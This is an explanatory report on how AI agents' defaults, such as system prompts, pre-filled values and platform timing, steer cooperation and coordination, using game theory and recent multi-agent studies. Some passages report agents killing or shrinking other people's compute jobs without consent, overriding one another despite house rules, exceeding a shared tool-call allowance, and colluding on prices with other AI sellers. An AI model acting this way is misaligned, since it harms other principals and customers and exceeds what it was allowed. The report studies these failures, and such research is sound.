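# Default settings of AI agents and how they affect cooperation and coordination between agents

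## What a default is when AI agents deal with one another

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by booking appointments, buying goods, or writing and merging code. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents of different principals now interact in shared codebases, calendars, markets and budgets. How they treat one another depends partly on settings their principals may never have chosen or even seen. A default is a setting, value or behaviour that stays in force unless someone, or the agent itself, changes it.

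*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates a case of this kind. Four researchers, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa, want to run 92 computing jobs overnight on one shared account. The jobs need 288 million output tokens (the chunks of text providers use to meter language models), and the account allows 100 million. Each researcher has a separate agent and tells it about the deadlines and consequences attached to their own jobs. The agents can submit and cancel jobs, and shrink or kill running ones, including other people's. They have no built-in shared goal. Their system prompt, or standing instructions, is the default text of a coding tool called pi. It covers reading and editing files and a preference for concise answers, but doesn't mention other people's agents. Any guidance on sharing has to come from elsewhere, such as the user's opening message or a policy file.

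Across scenarios like this one, with four to sixteen researchers, teams of separate agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished work worth 30% of the best achievable value, while a single agent serving everyone reached 64%. Defaults do not explain the whole gap, because the single agent also sees every request at once. But the example has most of the features of the problem this report covers: agents with different principals, a resource too small for all of them, and starting instructions written for a different task.

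### Where a default can sit

Some defaults come from training, such as a model's disposition, which is how it tends to act before anyone gives it a role, personality or strategy. In one trial in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them created git branches (separate lines of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Thirty human programmers would probably have chosen more varied names.

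The configuration is the text, rules, schedule and permissions that someone adds to a model to make a working agent. What it leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, because when the configuration doesn't cover something, the agent's behavior depends on the model's disposition. The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) draw on a shared energy reserve under a prompt that gives each one the objective of keeping itself running. The prompt includes a warning that heavy drawing can cut future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or cooperate. Everyday requests have similar gaps. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the best app an agent can build and never mentions spending, although avoiding a runaway bill is a primary concern.

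An interface can also contain a pre-filled value, which is already selected when the agent arrives but can be changed. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) added a line to the instructions of a resource game that named an amount to extract, followed by a sentence such as "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." The comparison condition omitted the line but was otherwise identical.

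The platform that agents run on also has defaults, in how it schedules agents and how it passes messages between them. In another setting that Paliskara and colleagues built, personal assistants fill a shared food order or booking. One user makes a special request, and that user's agent can message the others. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that placed it. The message was in that agent's working context at that point in only 47–67% of these runs, because the platform let an agent check out before all its messages had been delivered, and no principal had chosen that timing. The schedule may also have contributed to the 18 identical branch names, since agents that start one after another can see which names others have taken.

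Finally, defaults include what an agent initially knows about the others. The prompt in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) describes the other participant as a language model with different weights and a different context window, and says that this participant has 20 credits. Each round costs 10 credits, and an instance whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. A designer could delete the other participant's balance from the prompt, or describe that participant as a copy of the same model, without changing what any action earns. An agent may also start with no information about the others. Anthropic put three agents on one software system with instructions to rewrite it in three different languages, and at first none of them knew that the others existed.

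### Payoffs, dilemmas and coordination problems

In game theory, a payoff is what a participant gains or loses from a combination of choices. Suppose Nadia's agent and Viktor's agent each choose whether to hold back on a shared budget or take more from it. In each cell of the table, Nadia's payoff comes first and Viktor's second. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Viktor's agent holds back | Viktor's agent takes more |
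|---|---|---|
| **Nadia's agent holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Nadia's agent takes more** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, whose two options are usually called "cooperate" and "defect". A best response is the choice that earns a participant the most, given what the others do. Taking more earns Nadia 5 instead of 3 if Viktor's agent holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if it also takes more. Taking more is therefore her best response either way, and by symmetry it is Viktor's too. Both end up with 1, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. The outcome is still a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own.

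In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an example in which energy-management agents draw water from the same reservoir. Each draw makes sense for the agent's own task, but together the draws can empty the reservoir.

The stag hunt has a different structure. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

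| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **One hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **One hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, each hunter's best response is to match the other, so there are two Nash equilibria: both hunt the stag, or both hunt the hare. Both hunters do better with the stag, but which equilibrium they can reach depends on what each expects the other to do. A hunter who believes that the other will go for the stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, so the stag is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 3/4. A default that changes what agents expect of one another can therefore change their best responses without changing any of the payoffs in the table.

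In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the usual reasoning says a default should not change an agent's choice, because taking more gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. A default can still change behaviour there, since language models do not reliably play best responses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also summarises a disputed argument about near-copies. An agent facing a near-copy of itself may reason that the two will choose alike, compare the payoff of 3 if both hold back with 1 if both take more, and hold back. If that reasoning is sound, information about who the other agent is matters even in the dilemma.

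A coordination problem has more than one equilibrium, and participants do well if they settle on the same one. The stag hunt is an example that involves risk, since a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a purer example, since either side works if everybody uses it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen use driving to distinguish coordination from cooperation. Drivers need to settle on the same side, which is coordination, and they need a reason to stay on it when crossing over would let them overtake, which is cooperation.

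Good defaults can conflict in such problems. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the United States convention of pulling to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials when paired in simulated traffic, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Either convention would have worked well among drivers who shared it. The experiment is small and the models are old, but this kind of failure does not depend on the models being weak.

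### Changing a default, a payoff or the set of options

The resource game of Montero-Porras and colleagues is a good way to separate three kinds of intervention that are easy to confuse. Four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a common stock. If the group takes *X* in total, it earns 2.3*X* − 0.025*X*², which the players divide in proportion to what each took, so a player who takes *x* earns *x*(2.3 − 0.025*X*). The group earns the most when it takes 46 tokens in total, or 11.5 each. When all four play best responses, each takes 18.4, well above the group's optimum.

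Preselecting 26 in an interface that previously showed no selection changes the default. All 31 answers remain available with the same payoffs, so a player that cares only about payoffs, and learns nothing from the default, should ignore it. A charge on every token extracted would instead change the payoffs; at about 0.86 per token, the equilibrium would fall from 18.4 to the group optimum of 11.5. The experimenters also ran a version that removed options, allowing only 0, 15 or 30 while keeping the same payoff table.

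A default has an effect only while the agent leaves it alone. Changing the payoffs works only if the agent responds to payoffs, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen caution that this is less clear for AI agents than for paid human workers, because it depends on training. The payoffs in a table also usually belong to the principals, and an agent may not weigh them as its principal would. Removing an option works without the agent's cooperation, provided the agent really can no longer choose it.

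Agents can exceed a limit that they are only told about. In *Global Coherence* (2026), a team of agents shared an allowance of 20 calls to a software tool. When the agents saw a live count but nothing blocked further calls, the team exceeded the allowance in four of five runs. With fixed quotas of 14 calls for one agent and 6 for another, the team stayed within the allowance in all five. These are tiny samples from one model on one task, but the quota result hardly needs statistics, because the system blocks any call over quota. A written prohibition is closer to the live count, because agents can still break it. Paliskara and colleagues gave their personal assistants house rules against overriding one another, and overrides persisted.

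Instructions don't fit this scheme neatly. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), agents gather and trade sugar and spice in a simulated world. One configuration gives an agent the goal of accumulating maximum resources and defines success as the agent's own total. It then lists a "Default Policy", which includes refusing trades without a clear benefit to the agent, and "Default Beliefs", including that the world is zero-sum.

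The goal is more than a starting point because it determines what the agent counts as a payoff. The policy looks like a true default, since the agent starts with it but might drop it if generosity worked better. The beliefs are harder to classify. They change neither the options nor the true payoffs, but an agent that accepts them will work out its best responses from the wrong payoffs. If it believes the world is zero-sum, it will see no joint gain from cooperating, such as the stag in a stag hunt.

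As a rough test, an instruction sets a default if the agent would abandon it on learning that another action served its principal's purpose better. If the agent would follow it regardless, the instruction has become part of the goal or a constraint on it. Experiments often do not show which is the case. For example, one wording Montero-Porras and colleagues tried was "The system suggests", followed by the number and an invitation to choose freely. A model that picks the number may be anchoring on it or obeying what it takes for an order, and their design does not distinguish the two.

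### What studies measure

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, the share of choices that go to the cooperative option. Group payoff is the total everyone received, often given as a fraction of the best possible total, as in the 30% and 64% above. Agreement means participants settle on the same choice or compatible ones. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly as any outcome, among agents with partly differing goals, where someone could have done better without making anyone else worse off. Experimenters usually count something narrower. For example, Anthropic recorded whether each run with its three agents with incompatible rewriting orders ended by force, by all but one giving up, by truce, or not at all.

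These measures can conflict. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, and they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, so they agreed perfectly but got a poor payoff. In the shared-budget study, runs in which agents killed or shrank other people's jobs without consent usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario in which they didn't. A setting that raised the total there could easily have made things worse for the people whose jobs the agents killed.

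Harm to outsiders needs a separate measure, because the people harmed may not appear in the payoff table. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation as agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare, and lists exclusion and collusion among its possible downsides. Sellers who keep prices high together are cooperating in this sense, at their customers' expense.

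Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game in which all sellers paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the agents used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. The German petrol market, where many stations adopted automatic price-setting from 2017, offers a parallel with much simpler software. According to the research that Hammond and colleagues review, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors.

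## How starting settings select among possible group outcomes

The stag hunt has only two equilibria, but games with more players and options can have thousands, and a default can determine which one a group reaches. Whether the group stays there depends on whether an agent that reconsiders the default does best by keeping it, which varies from game to game.

### A threshold game, where a default can hold

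Besides their resource game, Montero-Porras and colleagues gave language models a threshold public-good game. Each of four players starts with 50 units in a private account and gives between 0 and 30 of them to a public account. Each player keeps their whole private account if the four give at least 60 units in total, and only 10% of it otherwise.

The paper is inconsistent about what happens to contributions. In the main text, players get them back if the group succeeds, and a figure caption adds a separate reward. The models' prompt includes neither, so the calculations here follow the prompt and assume that contributions are not returned. A player who contributes *c* then earns 50 − *c* if the group reaches 60, and 0.1(50 − *c*) if it doesn't.

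If all four players give 15, the total is exactly the 60 needed and each earns 35. A player who gives less makes the project fail and earns at most 5, and one who gives more earns less than 35. Nobody gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If all four give 0, each earns only 5, a seventh of what they would earn if all gave 15. This is also an equilibrium, because one player can add at most 30, so any contribution made alone is wasted.

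These are the only two equilibria in which all four players choose the same amount. There are also 19,870 unequal ones, because any set of contributions that adds up to exactly 60 is an equilibrium. Even a player who gives 30 ends up with 20, but would end up with at most 5 by giving less.

A pre-filled value of 15 can select one of these many equilibria if it leads players to expect 15 from one another, and they don't need to be very confident. If a player thinks the other three will all give 15 with probability *q* and otherwise all give 0, giving 15 earns 35*q* + 3.5(1 − *q*) on average, while giving 0 earns 5 for certain. Giving 15 is better once *q* exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, compared with 75% in the stag hunt. The threshold is low because a player who gives 15 when the others give 0 loses only 1.5, since failure wipes out most of the account anyway.

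A default of 15 works only if all four agents keep it. If each agent independently keeps the default with probability *p* and otherwise gives 0, this happens with probability *p*⁴. A default of 20 works if at least three agents keep it, and a default of 30 works if at least two do.

| Default | Keepers needed | Chance of success, *p* = 0.9 | Chance of success, *p* = 0.5 | Average earnings, *p* = 0.9 | Average earnings, *p* = 0.5 |
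|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 24.3 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 30.1 | 13.6 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.996 | 0.69 | 22.9 | 22.6 |

When each agent keeps the default nine times out of ten, a group of four with a default of 15 misses the required total of 60 about a third of the time. With a default of 30, the group almost never misses it, but four agents that all keep the default give 120, twice the requirement, and agents earn slightly less on average than with a default of 15. The default between 15 and 30 does best. If agents keep the default only half the time, 30 is clearly the best of the three.

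However, a default of 30 is not stable among agents that calculate their payoffs. When the other three give 30, a player who drops to 0 leaves the total at 90 and earns 50 instead of 20. Such agents will keep dropping out until only two contributors remain, each earning 20 while the others earn 50. A designer therefore has a reason to set the default at 15 if the worry is calculating agents, and to set it high if the worry is careless ones.

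The table also assumes that agents keep or drop the default independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model reading the same prompt. If four identical agents always make the same choice, every default in the table succeeds with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.5, this raises the chance of success for a default of 15 from 0.06 to 0.5 and lowers it for a default of 30 from 0.69 to 0.5. The extra contributions protect the group if one or two agents drop the default, but not if all four do. A designer also can't safely assume a value for *p*, because the default's effect on the models in the experiment ranged from almost none to almost complete, depending on the model and the wording.

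### A shared resource, where defaults fade

The resource game, in which a player who takes *x* of the group's *X* tokens earns *x*(2.3 − 0.025*X*), behaves differently. Write *Y* for what the other three take together, so that *X* = *x* + *Y*. The player's earnings are 2.3*x* − 0.025*x*² − 0.025*xY*, and they peak where 2.3 − 0.05*x* − 0.025*Y* = 0. The best response is therefore

*x* = 46 − *Y*/2.

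If all four players follow this rule and take the same amount, then *Y* = 3*x*, and each takes 18.4 at the equilibrium, compared with 11.5 at the group optimum. Each player earns about 8.5 at the equilibrium and 13.2 at the group optimum. At *X* = 92, or 23 each, tokens are worth nothing and players earn nothing. Beyond that point, they lose money.

Suppose an interface pre-fills 11 tokens and three players keep that setting. The fourth player does best by taking 29 or 30 tokens, which earns 21.75, compared with 13.2 for staying at 11. The other three then earn about 8 each. If the pre-filled value is 23 and three players keep it, the fourth does best by taking 11 or 12, which earns 3.3, compared with nothing for staying at 23. An agent that responds to its payoffs will therefore take more than a low default and less than a high one.

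The effect of the starting settings can fade quickly when agents take turns, each choosing its best response to what the others are currently taking. After one turn each, a group that started at 11 each has gone from a total of 44 to about 79, and a group that started at 23 each has gone from 92 to about 70. Further turns bring both groups to the equilibrium total of 73.6.

Identical agents could have more trouble settling. If all four revise at once, and each expects the others to repeat their last move, a group that starts at 11 each jumps to 29.5 each and then falls to 1.75. After that, it alternates between 30, the most the rules allow, and 1. This is a crude model of how an agent thinks, but it shows that adapting agents don't always settle.

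If the agents don't adapt, the default persists. Four agents that always accept 11 earn 13.2 each, and four that always accept 23 earn nothing. A mixed group ends up closer to the equilibrium than one might expect. If two agents stay at 11 and the other two settle into best responses, the adapting pair accept 23.3 each, which brings the total to 68.7. The adapting agents then earn 13.6 each, while the two that kept the cooperative default earn 6.4 each. The group keeps only about a third of the gain over the equilibrium that it would get if all four stayed at 11.

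All of this describes what calculating players would do. In the experiment, each model made a single choice with no feedback, so the results do not show whether language models adapt in this way.

### Groups that follow the majority

Agents can also settle on a common choice without payoffs to respond to. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) studied groups of language models whose only information was one another's choices.

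Each simulation starts with *N* agents split evenly between two options. At each step, the program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the option each currently supports. The prompt describes them as "all your friends" and asks the agent which option it wants to support. The reply becomes that agent's new choice. Agents do not see their own previous choice, and the prompt never asks them to agree. The simulation stops after 10*N* steps, or about ten turns per agent.

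The researchers measured the state of the group by *m*, the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by *N*. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. They found that the probability of an agent choosing the first option was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. When *β* is 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin, and when *β* is very large it always joins the bigger side. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet that tend to line up with one another.

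Whether a small majority tends to grow depends on *β*. In a group of 50, chance soon produces a split such as 27 to 23, for which *m* = 0.08. With *β* = 2, the next agent picks the leading option with probability 0.58, although only 54% of the group supports it, so the lead tends to widen. At 40 to 10, the probability is 0.92 and the current share is 80%. This tendency stops at about 49 to 1, which is close enough for chance to make the group unanimous. With *β* = 0.8, the probability at 27 to 23 is only 0.53, less than the 54% who support the option, so the lead tends to shrink.

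These two cases divide at *β* = 1, but full agreement in a large group requires a higher *β*. Even when everyone agrees, each agent asked to choose still departs from the shared option with a probability of roughly e^(−2*β*), so about *N* × e^(−2*β*) agents in a group of *N* differ from the rest at any time. That number drops below one when *β* exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Between the two thresholds, a group leans heavily towards one option, but a few agents still choose differently.

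The ten models were Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended somewhat to go against small majorities. De Marzo therefore slightly overstates the preprint's result in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* by saying that every model obeyed the same law.

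For most models, *β* falls as the group grows, while the level needed for full agreement rises. The two cross at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *β* was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. Beyond the crossing point, the expected time to agreement grows exponentially with group size, so in practice the group stays divided. When the researchers repeatedly split a group of 150 Llama agents along its disagreements, the resulting smaller groups held together.

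The estimates for large groups rest on very few runs, with only one timed run for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents. The models are also old. More capable models in the study generally had higher limits, so current ones can probably agree in larger groups. The title's comparison with human scale is loose because it relies on Dunbar's number, a debated limit on the size of a stable human social network.

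The task leaves out most of what matters in the two games above: payoffs, memory, a right answer and differences in what the agents know. The researchers also deliberately removed the default. Models strongly preferred "Yes" when the options were "Yes" and "No", so the main experiments used the letters *k* and *z* and swapped them at random. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That seems right where agents gain by matching one another. In the shared-resource game, though, following the majority is a mistake, because the best response to a group that takes a lot is to take little.

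#### Uneven starts and built-in preferences

A follow-up restored two of the missing features. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, varied the starting majority and used options that models have views about, with nine mostly newer models and 100 pairs of opinions. The formula gains one term:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

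The bias *h* has the same effect as extra group support for one option. A model with *h* = 0.2 facing an even split behaves as an unbiased model would if 60% of the group supported the first option.

Whether the starting split matters depends on how *h* compares with *β*. If *β* is 2, for example, a group has two stable outcomes when *h* lies between about −0.27 and 0.27, and a large enough starting majority can keep the group at the option its members would not otherwise favour. With a stronger bias, the group ends up at the favoured option wherever it starts.

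In groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B, the starting split of opinions affected the outcome for some opinion pairs but not others. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split moved towards the first. When 70% of agents started on the second, some runs ended on each opinion, and when 90% did, nearly all runs ended on the second. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", every starting split led to renewable energy. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range with two stable outcomes for Gemma, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. The paper uses "misalignment" to mean that a group settles against its own bias, regardless of the merits of the two opinions.

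A temporary influence can also have a lasting effect. The researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, waited until the group had switched to the gender option it did not favour, and then removed them. The group kept that option. With the energy pair, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. A default that applies only while a system is starting up could plausibly keep shaping what the agents do after it is removed, provided they observe one another's choices, as they do here.

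Unlike these agents, the agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) gain by agreeing. The program repeatedly pairs two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. Everyone using the first word is an equilibrium, and everyone using the second is an equally good one. To simulate large groups with fewer model calls, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents from those records. They checked this method against runs with the models themselves.

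Small groups could settle on either of two words, but large groups became predictable. GPT-4o agents showed no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in every run. Sometimes the group reversed its members' individual preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". Testing one agent can therefore mislead a designer about which convention a large group will adopt.

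### Improving on default instructions without predicting the outcome

If principals cannot tell which equilibrium their agents will reach, they may struggle to agree on anything better. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this problem with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or to swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both dare, they get −9 each. Suppose each principal expects their own agent to dare and the other to swerve. Each then expects 5, so a deal acceptable to both would have to total at least 10, but no outcome of the game totals more than 6. The principals therefore reach no deal, and their agents may both dare and get −9 each.

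Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, proposed a way around this. In their setting, each principal has an agent play a game for them and by default tells it to play as well as it can. A change to the agents' instructions is a *safe Pareto improvement* if it is guaranteed to leave every principal at least as well off as the default instructions would have, however the agents would have played.

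In the main example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints an agent that decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one country has an army, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets −5. Each country does better by raising an army whatever the other does, so under the default instructions both arm. If both demand the desert, they go to war.

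The new instructions tell the agents not to raise an army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. The table lists the first country's payoff first.

| What the agents choose | Default: both armed | New instructions: payoffs the agents use | New instructions: payoffs the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
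| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The agents face the same payoff numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now make clashing demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, the countries get what they would have got anyway. If the agents would have followed the game's symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands a quarter of the time, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the second country would always have given way, the payoffs stay the same. The countries don't need to know in advance which way the agents would have played.

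The instruction to treat a harmless clash as a war is essential, because an agent that used the true payoffs would always make unarmed demands, which carry no penalty. Both countries would then get 1 every time, leaving a country that would have got 2 by default worse off.

The argument relies on two assumptions about the agents. First, they never choose an option that gives them a lower payoff than some other option whatever the other agents do, and deleting such an option doesn't change how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way, where two games have the same structure if renaming the options and rescaling each player's payoffs makes them match. The principals also need a way to make their instructions visible and binding. Each instruction must apply only if the other principal gives a matching one, since otherwise a country could raise an army against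 an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5.

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context sometimes affect how people play, but they leave such cases out of their model. This looks like a serious gap for language models. The models in De Marzo's first study strongly preferred "Yes" to "No" when nothing else distinguished the options, and demanding a desert with an army differs from demanding it without one much more than those two words differ. A model might also fail to take the pretend war seriously. The theorems could still hold for agents built to satisfy the assumptions, but only tests could show that a given model satisfies them.

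Later work loosens other requirements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the agents play a symbolic version of the game after the principals have committed to what each symbolic outcome will mean in practice, including payments. They add to Chicken an option for the second player to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would normally never choose it, because swerving always gives a higher payoff. If the first player dares and the second swerves in the symbolic game, the second player concedes in the real game and the first pays 3 in compensation, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. With similar arrangements for the other outcomes, every payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so each player loses 2 instead of 9 in a crash. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements considerably more common.

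Another approach leaves the default strategies as they are. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each player submits a program that can read the other's. The programs first compute the outcome of the default strategies. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs contain a renegotiation clause, they replace it with one that is better for both players.

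Individual principals may not want a change even if it would benefit everyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, lists several obstacles in its research agenda. A principal may fear that the other side will demand more once clashes do less damage. The two sides may also prefer different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem. Some schemes require each side to verify how the other's agent would have behaved without the agreement, which is much harder than checking what it did. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) avoids this verification problem by studying promises that others can check by watching the game, such as never using certain actions. The Center's researchers report anecdotally that current models mostly reason poorly about such arrangements, even with plenty of background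 material, so agents may struggle to work them out for themselves.

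## Pre-filled values in shared-resource and contribution games

How often agents keep a pre-filled number affects whether a default of 15 gets a group to its threshold and whether a default of 23 wastes a shared resource. Montero-Porras and colleagues measured this for seven language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. Each model played both the resource game and the threshold contribution game.

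### How the experiment worked

The prompt described the model as a participant in a behavioural experiment and instructed it to return only the choice it most preferred. The last line set the default and began with words such as "Your extraction this round: 26".

In the resource game, the researchers used six pre-filled values: 0, 11 (close to the group optimum), 18 (close to the equilibrium), 23, 26 and the maximum of 30. In an earlier experiment with people, 23 was the exploitative default. The researchers added 26 because it matches no benchmark, and reasoned that a model choosing it could only be following the default. In the contribution game, they used 0, the equal share of 15, and the maximum of 30.

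A single reply shows little about how close the model came to giving a different one, so the researchers read the probabilities behind the reply instead of collecting hundreds more. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For these seven models, the researchers could retrieve the five most likely tokens at each step. Some models write 26 as one token, but others write "2" and then "6", so the probability of 26 is the probability of "2" multiplied by the probability that "6" follows. A lone "2" counts as the answer 2 only if the model then stops. The researchers treated a case as unreliable if the valid answers they could see had a combined probability below 0.90.

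Their main measure is net pull, the rise in the probability that a model picks a value once that value is shown as the default:

net pull = *P*(*d* when *d* is pre-filled) − *P*(*d* when nothing is pre-filled).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with no default starts its answer with "2" with probability 0.50 and then continues with "6" with probability 0.04, so it chooses 26 with probability 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.02. With 26 pre-filled, the two probabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.93, so it chooses 26 with probability 0.88. The net pull is 0.88 − 0.02 = 0.86.

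Net pull counts only exact matches with the default. A model that moves from 10 to 25 when the default is 26 has a net pull of zero, even though it moved almost all the way. Another measure, which also counts partial movement toward the default, showed the same main effect of wording. Net pull is also limited by how often a model picks the value without the default. If it already does so 70% of the time, pre-filling that value can add at most 0.30.

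### Four sentences around the same number

The table shows the four sentences, using 26 as an example default, and each sentence's mean net pull across all models and default values.

| Sentence after the pre-filled number | Resource game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Explicit: "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
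| Permissive: "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Instructive: "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

On average, every wording made agents more likely to choose the default in both games, and the permissive sentence had the weakest effect in both. The instructive sentence had a stronger effect than the neutral one in the resource game but a weaker effect in the contribution game.

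The four sentences differ less than their labels suggest, since all of them let the model choose another number. Each label was also tested with only one sentence, so another permissive sentence might have a different effect. All but the neutral sentence repeat the number, which could explain some of the gap between the neutral and explicit versions, but not the weak effect of the permissive sentence. The instructive sentence may carry some authority because it mentions "the system". *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) notes that phrases such as "As your supervisor" can shift a model's behaviour without changing its task. But authority doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the instructive sentence didn't help in the contribution game as well.

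Individual models varied far more than these averages. The next table gives the probability that each model took 26 from the shared resource when 26 was the default. A dash marks a case the researchers excluded.

| Model | Neutral | Explicit | Permissive | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.90 | 0.99 | – | – |
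| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.5 mostly rejected 26 under the neutral wording and mostly accepted it under the explicit wording, although the two mean nearly the same thing. GPT-5.1 accepted 26 almost regardless of the wording. The weakening effect of the permissive wording also has exceptions, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano were more likely to accept 26 under it than under the neutral wording.

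Llama 3.3 ignored a default of 26, but it followed a default of 18 with a probability of at least 0.99 under three of the wordings. Under the permissive wording, that probability fell to zero. Whether Llama follows a default therefore depends on both the value and the wording.

The value 26 is also easier to defend than the researchers suggest. It is the best response when the other three players take 40 tokens in total, or about 13 each, so a model that predicted restraint from the others could calculate 26. The jumps in choices between wordings are better evidence that models follow the default, because the pre-filled value and the payoffs stay the same.

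### What this means for someone setting a default

The permissive sentence produced the lowest average net pull across models at each of the six values in the resource game, including the cooperative 11. A designer therefore can't use it to protect a group from harmful defaults while keeping the benefit of good ones.

Gemma 4's earnings can depend heavily on the default value. Its average net pull under the instructive wording was 1.00, meaning it followed practically any number it was given. If the default is 11, four copies that each take 11 tokens earn 13.2 apiece. With the same wording but a default of 26, they take 104 tokens in total, each token is worth −0.3, and each copy loses 7.8.

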